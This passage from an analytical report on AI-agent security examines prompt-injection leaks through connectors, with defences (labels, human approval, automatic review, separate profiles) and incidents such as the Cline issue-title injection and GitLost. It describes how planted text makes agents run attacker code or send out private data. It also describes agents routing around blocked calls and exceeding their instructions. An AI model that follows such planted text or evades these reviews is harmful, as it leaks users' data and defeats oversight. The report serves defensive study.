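There is no reliable way to trace which parts of the context influenced a given sentence in a model's output. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a system can currently only assume that the output inherits the labels of everything that went in. Paraphrases therefore keep the labels of their sources, but the approach leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, and after an hour of mixed work the system treats even a sentence about the weather as private and untrusted.

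*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing the all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the strict tracking and adds a content checker, which receives all the private records that may have influenced a message and checks the message for paraphrases of them or coded references to them. It could let through an answer such as "the crash came from a rounding error". But the checker follows a prompt, so the decision again depends partly on a model's judgment.

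### How many tasks the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and with the rules none did. But the researchers had marked every data field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted. A company labeling its own data doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so the result shows only that the rules work when the labels are right.

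The same agent completed far fewer tasks under the rules, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Environment | Tasks completed without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% |

The unweighted average fell from 84% to 42%. Completion of the travel tasks didn't fall, because many of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data goes to the wrong reader. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Some designs keep untrusted text away from the planning model. One of them, the researchers' own FIDES, completed an average of 50% of tasks under the rules.

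The labels also allow a small leak. An attacker who can see which calls an agent makes, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost all publicly visible calls after the agent has read private data.

Users can already try part of the method. They have to switch on the labels in GitHub's MCP server. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental setting that enforces the labels for selected GitHub tools but not yet for other servers. A Microsoft gateway can add labels to a server that has none, but someone has to write a labeling function for each tool and write or choose a policy.

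GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost attack, records which private repositories data came from but doesn't yet act on that information. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says the filter therefore can't prevent leaks between repositories.

The labels are also still unsettled. Microsoft describes issues in private repositories as trusted, while the documentation for GitHub's server code labels all issue text untrusted. Under Microsoft's version, if a company copied customers' complaints into a private repository, an attacker's complaint would count as trusted.

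### How well people review tool calls

Many of these designs rely on human approval when the rules don't settle a case. The value of that approval depends partly on what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show a command but not its effects, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

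Anthropic has published the most data on approval, all of it from its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most commands are safe, and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so these rates alone don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when asked about something they care about.

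In a more direct test of attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and risked nothing of their own, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. And a leak, like the pull request in the GitHub demonstration, is often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

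Many users have stopped reviewing calls. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands at least once. Users skip review more often as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

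Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, and interprets the pattern as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The reason matters little for leaks, because interrupting the agent doesn't help once it has sent the data.

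### Automatic review

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between repeatedly approving calls and relying on an automatic review they can't inspect. Claude Code's auto mode takes the second approach. It became the default on several plans in August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic announced it as the default for most Claude apps. The published measurements cover only Claude Code.

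In auto mode, one check scans tool results and adds a warning if it finds injected instructions. A separate model then reviews the riskier tool calls. It receives the user's messages and the calls but not the tool results, so a stranger's text can't reach it directly. However, without those results it often can't determine where the data in a call came from. Anthropic partly compensates by having it check whether a pull request or code upload is going to a public, private or trusted repository. This check looks well suited to stopping the GitHub attack, though Anthropic doesn't report a test of it.

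In the experiment with the paid testers, the automatic review blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that the review had allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

In other tests described in the earlier post, the review missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. The review wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

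Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The effect of automatic review is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review. OpenAI has since updated its review.

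When the review blocks a call, the agent looks for another way to finish the task. This is useful when the task is harmless, but an agent under an attacker's influence may also look for another way to send data out. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Separate profiles

A user can also keep public and private work apart without new software by setting up two profiles. One has access to a browser and public repositories but no private connectors. The other has access to the mailbox and company files but can't browse the web or post in public. Meta similarly recommends running a web research assistant in a sandboxed browser without the user's saved logins.

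The separation has to include the disk, because two profiles with different connectors are not really separate if they share a home folder or a stored memory. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent with a command line can find credentials in configuration files, SSH keys and logs. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container behind a firewall.

The user has to carry information between the profiles manually. If he pastes a web page into the private profile, any instructions on the page come with it. A mailbox fits neither profile well, because it contains both strangers' messages and private ones. Nobody appears to have measured how many leaks separate profiles prevent, or how long people keep the profiles separate.

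### Administrator settings

A company can decide centrally which connectors its employees may use, and can disable individual write actions or require approval for them. In Claude Code, administrators can turn off auto mode or list actions that it must never allow, even at a user's request. If the settings are well chosen, these controls protect employees who approve prompts without reading them.

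GitHub's Agentic Workflows has a setting for which repositories an agent may read. According to GitHub's reference, the default is "all", so unless someone changes it, only the agent's token limits what the agent can read. A sample configuration from GitHub narrows the setting to every repository in one organization. The agent in GitLost could still have read the private file under that configuration, because the file and the public issue belonged to the same organization. Listing only the public repository would have prevented the leak, regardless of who wrote the issue.

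Such settings usually apply to one connector at a time. An administrator may approve a mail connector and a web browser for good reasons without noticing that some employees use both in the same session.

### Scanners for dangerous combinations

Invariant Labs' scanner is meant to find such combinations before an attacker does. The company, which was selling the product, says its analyzer found the GitHub leak, but its post on the attack gives no detection or false alarm rates.

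Zhao and colleagues conclude that tools that look for malicious servers, such as Snyk's agent scanner, can't detect a leak that uses several harmless servers together. This conflicts with Invariant Labs' description of its flow analysis, which it designed for that case. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing the flow analysis. They recommend monitoring sequences of tool calls, but they don't report testing that either.

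Even an accurate scanner would raise many alarms. It would correctly flag an assistant with a web fetcher, a file reader and a mail sender, which together provide all three capabilities, but the user would probably keep all three tools anyway. Invariant Labs' scanner can also monitor calls as they happen, but only MCP traffic that the user routes through it, which would exclude calls to a code editor's built-in file reader.

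### Choosing among the measures

| Measure | Condition it removes | Tasks it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repository per session | Access to other repositories' private data | Work across repositories | A seller's published rule, no trial |
| Labels on the whole context | The exit, for readers not allowed to see the data | About half in one benchmark with an older model | A test by the method's developers |
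| Approval of each call | Any condition, if the user notices | Few, but many interruptions | A vendor's experiment, in which 13.6% noticed |
| Automatic review | Mainly the exit | 0.4% of ordinary calls blocked | Vendor's tests, some run by outside companies |
| Separate profiles | Private data in one profile, the exit in the other | Work that needs both profiles | Reasoning only |
| Administrator settings | Whatever the administrator switches off | Everything that needs it | Product documentation |
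| Combination scanner | None by itself | None | Sellers' claims |

A developer with public and private projects can easily separate them today, and narrower tokens or read-only modes strengthen the separation. Someone who wants an assistant to answer email has no similarly easy option. Each email thread has its own set of readers, so once the agent has read two or three threads, the user is often the only person allowed to see everything in the context. Under the label rules, the user would then have to approve nearly every reply to a stranger.

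The question he is asked may affect whether he catches a leak at that point. Microsoft proposes a dialog that shows who would gain access to the information and where any untrusted text came from. A message like "Marco will learn something that Priya sent only to you" is easier to judge than a tool name and a block of text. Microsoft hasn't reported whether people decide better with such a dialog.

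## Whether these leaks form one class of vulnerability

The measures for limiting a session work in much the same way for a code host, a mailbox or a help desk, which suggests that the leaks have a common cause. Security specialists group flaws with a common cause into classes. SQL injection, for example, is a class because the same repair works in any program. If the leaks through connectors also form a class, a company can prepare for the next leak without knowing which product it will affect.

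The main argument for a single class is that the same three conditions make a leak possible in any service. Text planted in GitHub issues, Gmail messages, Salesforce leads and Jira tickets has caused private data to leak, although these services presumably share very little code. Willison (2025) opened his note on the Jira attack with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, attributes four attacks to one flaw. Different research teams reported them within ten days in July 2026, and they included one on Claude's browser extension and one that used poisoned memory.

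Repairing one product also leaves the others exposed. Google had resolved GeminiJack by November 2025, but in January 2026 Miggo disclosed another leak through Gemini, which copied data into calendar events that the attacker could see at many companies. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google has since fixed that flaw too. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how planted text made Atlassian's own AI agent send out Jira tickets and internal documents, despite settings that let an organization restrict web search. Sometimes a repair doesn't fully protect even the product it was made for. Zvika Babo of Radware, who had helped find ShadowLeak, reported ZombieAgent less than two months after OpenAI fixed the earlier flaw.

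Part of the claim is true by definition, however, because data can't reach an attacker without a way out. The claim is more than a definition only if attacks often succeed where the three conditions are present, and if removing one of them stops the leak in any product. A simpler test for a single incident is whether the data would have leaked without the planted text. If so, something else caused the leak.

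### A bug at Asana and a theft at Salesloft

Asana, which makes project-planning software, released an MCP server as an optional feature on 1 May 2025. A bug in it could show users data from other companies' accounts. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana kept the server offline until 17 June and reset every connection. Nudge Security lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk and reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. Asana found no sign of an attack, and nobody is known to have looked at another company's data.

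Asana had failed to keep its customers' data separate, so an employee who asked an ordinary question could have received another customer's tasks. There was no injected text for a filter to find, and a more robust model would not have prevented the leak. Correcting the code fully solved the problem.

The theft from Salesloft looks more like the leaks through connectors, because it involved an AI product and Salesforce records. Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into Salesforce leads. To do this, it holds OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's client note, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data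 out of Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that they searched the data for more credentials, such as cloud keys, and read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The thieves used the tokens directly, so the theft didn't depend on a model reading or following instructions. Customers had to revoke the tokens to shut the thieves out. The theft resembles the injection cases in that Salesforce received valid requests from an authorized account. Tokens with narrower permissions limit the damage in both cases, but the causes are different.

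### Database servers without proper checks

Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, examined about 300 official MCP servers in a study it presented in 2026 and described flaws in three that connect assistants to databases. The server for Apache Doris checked the query but not the database name sent with it, so an attacker could put extra commands in the name. Apache patched this ordinary SQL injection flaw in December 2025. StarTree's server for Apache Pinot let anyone who could reach it over the network run queries without logging in. StarTree has added a login option, but a weak query check is still in the code. Alibaba's server similarly let anyone retrieve descriptions of database tables, and Alibaba declined to change it.

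An attacker can exploit the Pinot and Alibaba flaws without an assistant. The Doris flaw requires access to a connected client. Planted text might give an attacker that access, because the model fills in the database name, but a dishonest employee could also enter a malicious name by hand. Checking the name properly stops both attacks, which is a good reason to keep this flaw in its existing class.

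### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical vulnerability in Anthropic's development kits, because the kits run any command they receive. The command runs even if it doesn't start a server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. OX Security estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, and its researchers ran commands on six companies' live services.

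Anthropic told OX Security that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user can approve or refuse the change to the configuration file. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also called the behavior expected, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. Anthropic later advised developers to use such connections with caution. ARMO, another security company, accepted the findings but objected to the emphasis on MCP. Code editors and package managers have run commands from configuration files for years.

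Anthropic's answer makes sense for a code editor that asks before it saves a change. It doesn't cover a web application that lets a stranger enter the command, although that is arguably the developer's mistake. It also doesn't fit the code editor Windsurf, where OX Security says the attack needed no action by the user. OX Security proposed that the kits accept only commands from an approved list, which would protect careless developers whoever is to blame.

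Most of this dispute has little to do with planted text. OX Security describes four routes to running a command, and only one uses prompt injection. The others are web interfaces open to strangers, ways around the safeguards in some products, and malicious entries in MCP marketplaces. Of the ten vulnerabilities it lists, only the one in Windsurf involves prompt injection. An attacker who can run commands on a computer can search it and copy files without using a model.

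### Anthropic's Git server

Some cases have two causes. Git is a program that records changes to code, and Anthropic's Git server lets an assistant work with repositories on the user's computer. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in it. A user could restrict the server to one repository, but the server did not check tool calls against that setting. It would also turn any folder into a repository, and the model could then read the files there. Finally, it passed arguments to Git without checking them, so a caller could overwrite files.

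Instructions planted in a readme file, an issue or a web page could exploit all three. The stolen text would reach only the model's context, so the attacker would still need another tool to send it out. If the assistant could also write files, for example through Anthropic's filesystem server, the attacker could run code on the user's computer.

The missing repository check is a common type of bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, classes it as path traversal, in which a program accesses files outside the folder it should work in. But a local server runs with the user's rights, so a user gains little from tricking it into opening files he can already open. The bug became dangerous because a stranger could influence the arguments passed to the server through the model.

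Cyata reported the problem on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as "informative" the next day. Anthropic accepted the findings in September, after a second report, and fixed the server on 17 December. The server now checks that each path lies inside the permitted repository. This fixes the bug, but an attacker can still use planted text to ask the model to read anything in that repository. A company using this server therefore needed to install the update and consider which other tools ran beside it.

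### Injected text used outside research

The clearest case of an outsider using injected text against a live agent involves the coding agent Cline. In December 2025, its developers set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude analyzed every new issue and could run system commands. The researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in an issue's title could make Claude run an attacker's code. That code could then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline by tampering with temporary files shared with the publishing workflow.

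Khan reported this on 1 January 2026. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem* that Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within half an hour, but deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the agent OpenClaw. That version was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it and no theft of user data.

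In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the attack to an issue that an unknown GitHub user opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. The user had apparently copied the text from a public repository where Khan was testing the flaw. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says he never tested on Cline's own repository. The attacker's scripts have been deleted, so the link between the issue and the stolen token is an inference, though a reasonable one. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a demonstration better than a malicious campaign.

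All three conditions were present at Cline, since a stranger wrote the title, the credentials were within reach and Claude could run commands. But the attack also depended on the shared store, so it is a mixed case like the Git server. It was also far smaller than the largest theft in this area, which needed no injection at all:

| Incident | Role of planted text | Data taken |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | None, thieves used stolen tokens | Records from possibly more than 700 organizations |
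| postmark-mcp | None, the server's code was malicious | Copies of outgoing email, amount unknown |
| Cline | Made the agent run an attacker's code | Publishing credentials |
| Asana | None, the server had a bug | None known |

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. Gemini sorted the matches, and then people checked them. Many were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI agents stay away. A few were attempts to steal data, but these were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the methods researchers published in 2025.

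Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, although it gives no counts. The search is also poorly suited to finding attacks on connectors. The archive doesn't contain private mailboxes, support tickets or shared documents, and a list of typical phrases would probably miss an email worded as routine business, like the one in ShadowLeak.

Other companies have also found planted instructions in use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found them on live websites. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the security research group Unit 42 described a page with instructions meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, which is real abuse but not theft of private data. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals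 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way.

There seems to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a criminal using planted text to steal a user's private data through a connector. This may be because thieves had easier methods. They used the Drift tokens to open hundreds of organizations' records and didn't have to rely on a model following planted instructions. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

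Another explanation is that victims don't notice. Data that leaks from the vendor's servers or through a normal reply to a ticket leaves few traces. This could hide a small number of thefts, but it is a less convincing explanation for large thefts. The Drift thieves also used valid credentials, yet Google issued its warning eight days after the last thefts it had dated.

### Objections to a single class

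One objection is that the class is too broad to help anyone repair a product. A programmer who learns that a bug is a path traversal knows to check the path. Salesforce could not have learned from the label "a leak through planted text" that one of its trusted domains had expired, nor Microsoft that it had missed one way of writing a link, so each vendor had to find its own mistake.

That is true of patches, but the class is more useful to people who choose and combine products. An administrator can see that a new mail connector supplies the last of the three conditions before anyone attacks it. A vendor can also judge how long a repair is likely to last. OpenAI's rule against altering web addresses still allowed live requests, which ZombieAgent used. The leaks resemble phishing more than SQL injection, because companies can recognize phishing and limit its harm, but nobody expects a patch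 to end it.

The evidence for a single class also comes mostly from researchers, who decide what the token covers, whether calls need approval and what the planted text says, and who rarely publish failures. Their demonstrations therefore can't show how common the leaks are, but they can show that the same method works on different services, which matters more for deciding whether the leaks form one class. Unpublished failures could still make the three conditions look more dangerous than they are. Even in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, one of ten complete chains of tools never leaked anything, and newer models resist planted instructions much more often. The conditions therefore make a leak possible but may not be enough to cause one.

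Vendors raise a different objection, that the behavior is intended. Slack said this about searching public channels, and ServiceNow said it about its cooperating agents. They were right that each part did its job, but users had not agreed to the result. Vendors also give this answer about quite different problems. The Hacker News reports that Google said the services were "working as intended" when the security company XM Cyber showed that someone with minimal permissions could take over more powerful accounts in Google's Vertex AI. The answer is thus a poor guide to the kind of flaw involved. It also isn't always final, since Slack released a patch after all and Anthropic accepted Cyata's findings.

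### What would count against a single class

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin has tested a similar claim about an ordinary code flaw, server-side request forgery. A server with this flaw fetches any address an agent gives it without checking where it leads, so an attacker may be able to reach internal systems. In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the cause was structural and predicted that, if so, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake.

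By October, Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city had fixed the flaw. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, adds that JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched such addresses. JPMorgan's developers therefore seem to have introduced the flaw themselves, which supports the prediction. But five positive cases are weak evidence unless we know how many servers Mohiuddin examined and found sound.

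A fair test for leaks through planted text would cover many connectors that meet all three conditions, with the same model, approval settings and attack time for each, and would report failed attacks as well as successful ones. If mailboxes leaked regularly and databases hardly ever did, the type of service would matter more than the one-class argument implies. If hardly anything leaked, even after months of adaptive attacks, the three conditions would no longer be a useful warning, and the older leaks would look like a weakness of earlier models.

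The argument would also be weaker if every leak depended on a separate bug and stopped for good once the vendor fixed it. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak fit that description fairly well, because each needed a gap in a product's defenses to get the data out. The GitHub demonstration and the ServiceNow attack don't, because the tools worked as designed.
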